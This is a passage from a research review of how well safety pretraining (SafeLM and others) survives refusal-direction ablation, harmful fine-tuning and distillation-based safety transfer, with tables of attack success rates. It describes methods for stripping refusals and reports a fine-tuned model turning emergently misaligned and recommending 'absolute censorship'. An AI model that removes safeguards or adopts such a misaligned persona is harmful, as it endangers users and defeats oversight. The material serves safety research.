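Refusal ablation is a more targeted change than fine-tuning. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues compared ten models with their ablated versions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Six were models from the SafeLM project, trained on different versions of its pretraining text, and the other four were SmolLM2, Llama 3.3, GLM-4 and Qwen 3.

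Before ablation, the SafeLM variant trained on safe and rewritten pages refused harmful prompts most often, but ablation removed many of those refusals. The variants trained on unfiltered text or only on safe pages also lost refusals. Adding either warning tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten pages reduced the loss, and the variant with both lost the least. The models seldom refused harmless prompts, and ablation hardly changed that.

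Agnihotri and colleagues think several kinds of safety text spread the relevant signals over many directions, so removing one direction leaves the others in place. They didn't measure this spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone gives the most fragile safety, but none of the six variants had refusal dialogues without rewritten pages.

With only 50 harmful prompts, small differences in refusal rate are weak evidence. If a model refuses 40 of them, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The large drops are probably real, especially since each model answered the same prompts before and after ablation. The ranking of the variants that lost only a few refusals is much less certain.

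Qwen 3 lost no refusals when Agnihotri and colleagues tried to remove its refusal direction. They may have removed the wrong direction, or Qwen 3's refusals may not depend on any single direction, which would be a sign of durable safety. The first explanation seems likelier, because ablation worked well on earlier Qwen models. They used the same settings for every model, and the method they describe centres the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately. That would cancel the average difference between the two groups, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. Adding the removed direction to Qwen 3's activations on harmless prompts would help show which explanation is correct, because the right direction should make the model refuse them. Agnihotri and colleagues report no such check, and they limit their claim about Qwen 3 to their own set-up.

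The same doubt applies to the SafeLM variants that kept their refusals. Warning tags and refusal dialogues may have spread safety more widely within the model, or they may only have changed which direction the ablation method found. If they only changed the direction found, ablating a better-chosen direction might remove those refusals too.

### Harmful fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main post-trained models on three sets of harmful advice, covering medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. All four became emergently misaligned on every set. The rates varied, but no pretraining text consistently led to lower rates than the others. Before this fine-tuning, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time. After fine-tuning on the harmful financial advice, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what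 it would do as ruler of the world.

One possible reason is that the documents changed what the models learned about AIs but not what they learned about people. The harmful characters behind emergent misalignment seem to resemble fictional villains, abusers and sarcastic commentators, most of whom are human. The filter that removed pages about AI would still have left many such characters in the training text. Harmful fine-tuning could then move the Assistant towards one of them, even if the model had learned to expect AIs to behave well.

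SafeLM held up better in a different test. *Can Native Safety Travel?* replaced part of the GSM8K training data with unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and then tested the models on 500 other BeaverTails questions. SafeLM gave harmful answers to 23.2% of them after training on data that was 20% unsafe, and to 40.8% when 40% of the data was unsafe. The ordinary SmolLM2 gave harmful answers to 38.4% after training on GSM8K's maths problems alone, and to 57.4% when 10% of the data was unsafe.

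These results don't contradict Tice and colleagues', because answering harmful questions is a different failure from becoming malicious in general. SafeLM's weak general abilities may also make it look safer here than it is. Even so, its safety clearly declined as the share of unsafe answers grew, so safety pretraining slowed the loss but didn't prevent it.

### Passing pretrained safety to another model

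Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for every model, so in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's durable safety to models with ordinary pretraining. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own replies and learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities at each position. Here the teacher was SafeLM. Training reduces the divergence between the two models' probabilities, calculated in the same way as Qi and colleagues' divergence between chat and base models.

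If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and SafeLM gives it 0.05, that token contributes 0.5 × log (0.5 / 0.05), or about 1.15, to the divergence, so training pushes its probability down. This correction applies throughout the reply, including the middle of a harmful answer, which ordinary safety training rarely reaches. The student also trains on ordinary post-training conversations to keep its other abilities.

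The table compares this method with several alternatives. Attack success rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and general ability is the average score on four benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success before maths | Attack success after maths | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 trained on its own replies, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
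| SmolLM2 trained on SafeLM's replies | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 trained on its own replies, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

How durable the student's safety was depended on both the teacher and the training method. Training on SafeLM's replies made the student very safe at first, but that safety was no more durable than safety from ordinary post-training. Correcting the student's own replies didn't make its safety more durable either when the teacher was an ordinary safety-trained model.

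The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After maths training, the attack success rate was 11.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used the method and 18.7% for one given ordinary safety post-training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. In a model that also handles images, fine-tuning on science questions raised the rate from zero to 8.8% with SafeLM as teacher and to 33.3% with ordinary safety training.

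The transferred safety offered little protection against harmful fine-tuning. When 10% of the training data was unsafe, the SmolLM2 student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of the BeaverTails questions, compared with 57.4% for the version with ordinary safety post-training. When 20% or more was unsafe, the two models were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM remained much safer.

Shang and colleagues suggest that the method works because it corrects the student's own mistakes. As evidence, they show that the method lowered the probability of five harmful words almost as much as safety pretraining did, while ordinary safety post-training hardly changed it. But they chose words that both the student and SafeLM strongly suppress, so the result illustrates their explanation more than it tests it.

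The students had ordinary pretraining, so at least some durable safety can come from a later stage. Learning safety early therefore can't be the whole reason SafeLM's safety lasts. But the teacher learned its safety in pretraining, and the study had no teacher whose safety was equally durable but came from post-training alone.

The researchers used the same method to try to reduce Zephyr-7B's knowledge of hazardous biology. The teacher was a *Deep Ignorance* model, pretrained on text without hazardous biology. After distillation, Zephyr-7B scored 31.3% on questions about the subject, and maths training raised this only to 32.0%. With a standard unlearning method, the score started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after the same training. The study didn't retrain Zephyr-7B on biology papers, a much harder test that O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models.

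### Results by type of change

In the table, "ordinary" refers to the comparison model without the safety text or transferred safety.

| Later change | Safety before the change | What survived | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals and moral education | Part of it: attack success of 23.0%, ordinary 38.8% | *Safety Pretraining* |
| Maths problems | Released SafeLM model | Nearly all: attack success of 0.8%, ordinary 14.2% | *Can Native Safety Travel?* |
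| Maths problems | Safety transferred from SafeLM to SmolLM2 | Most of it: attack success of 5.2%, ordinary 14.2% | *Can Native Safety Travel?* |
| Programming and multiple-choice questions | Documents about well-behaved AIs | Nearly all: misalignment rates about unchanged | Tice and colleagues |
| DPO on general preferences | Safety text at the end of pretraining, then SFT | Most refusals: a loss of 24 points, ordinary 32 | Lu and colleagues |
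| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | Safety text at the end of pretraining, then SFT | Most refusals: a loss of 6 points, ordinary 17 | Lu and colleagues |
| Refusal ablation | Safe and rewritten pages only | Many refusals lost | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Refusal ablation | Rewritten pages with tags, refusals or both | Most refusals, unless the ablation missed its target | Agnihotri and colleagues |
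| Maths problems with 20% unsafe answers | Released SafeLM model | Part of it: harmful answers to 23.2% of questions | *Can Native Safety Travel?* |
| Maths problems with 20% unsafe answers | Safety transferred from SafeLM to SmolLM2 | No advantage over ordinary safety post-training | *Can Native Safety Travel?* |
| Harmful advice | Documents about well-behaved AIs | No consistent advantage | Tice and colleagues |
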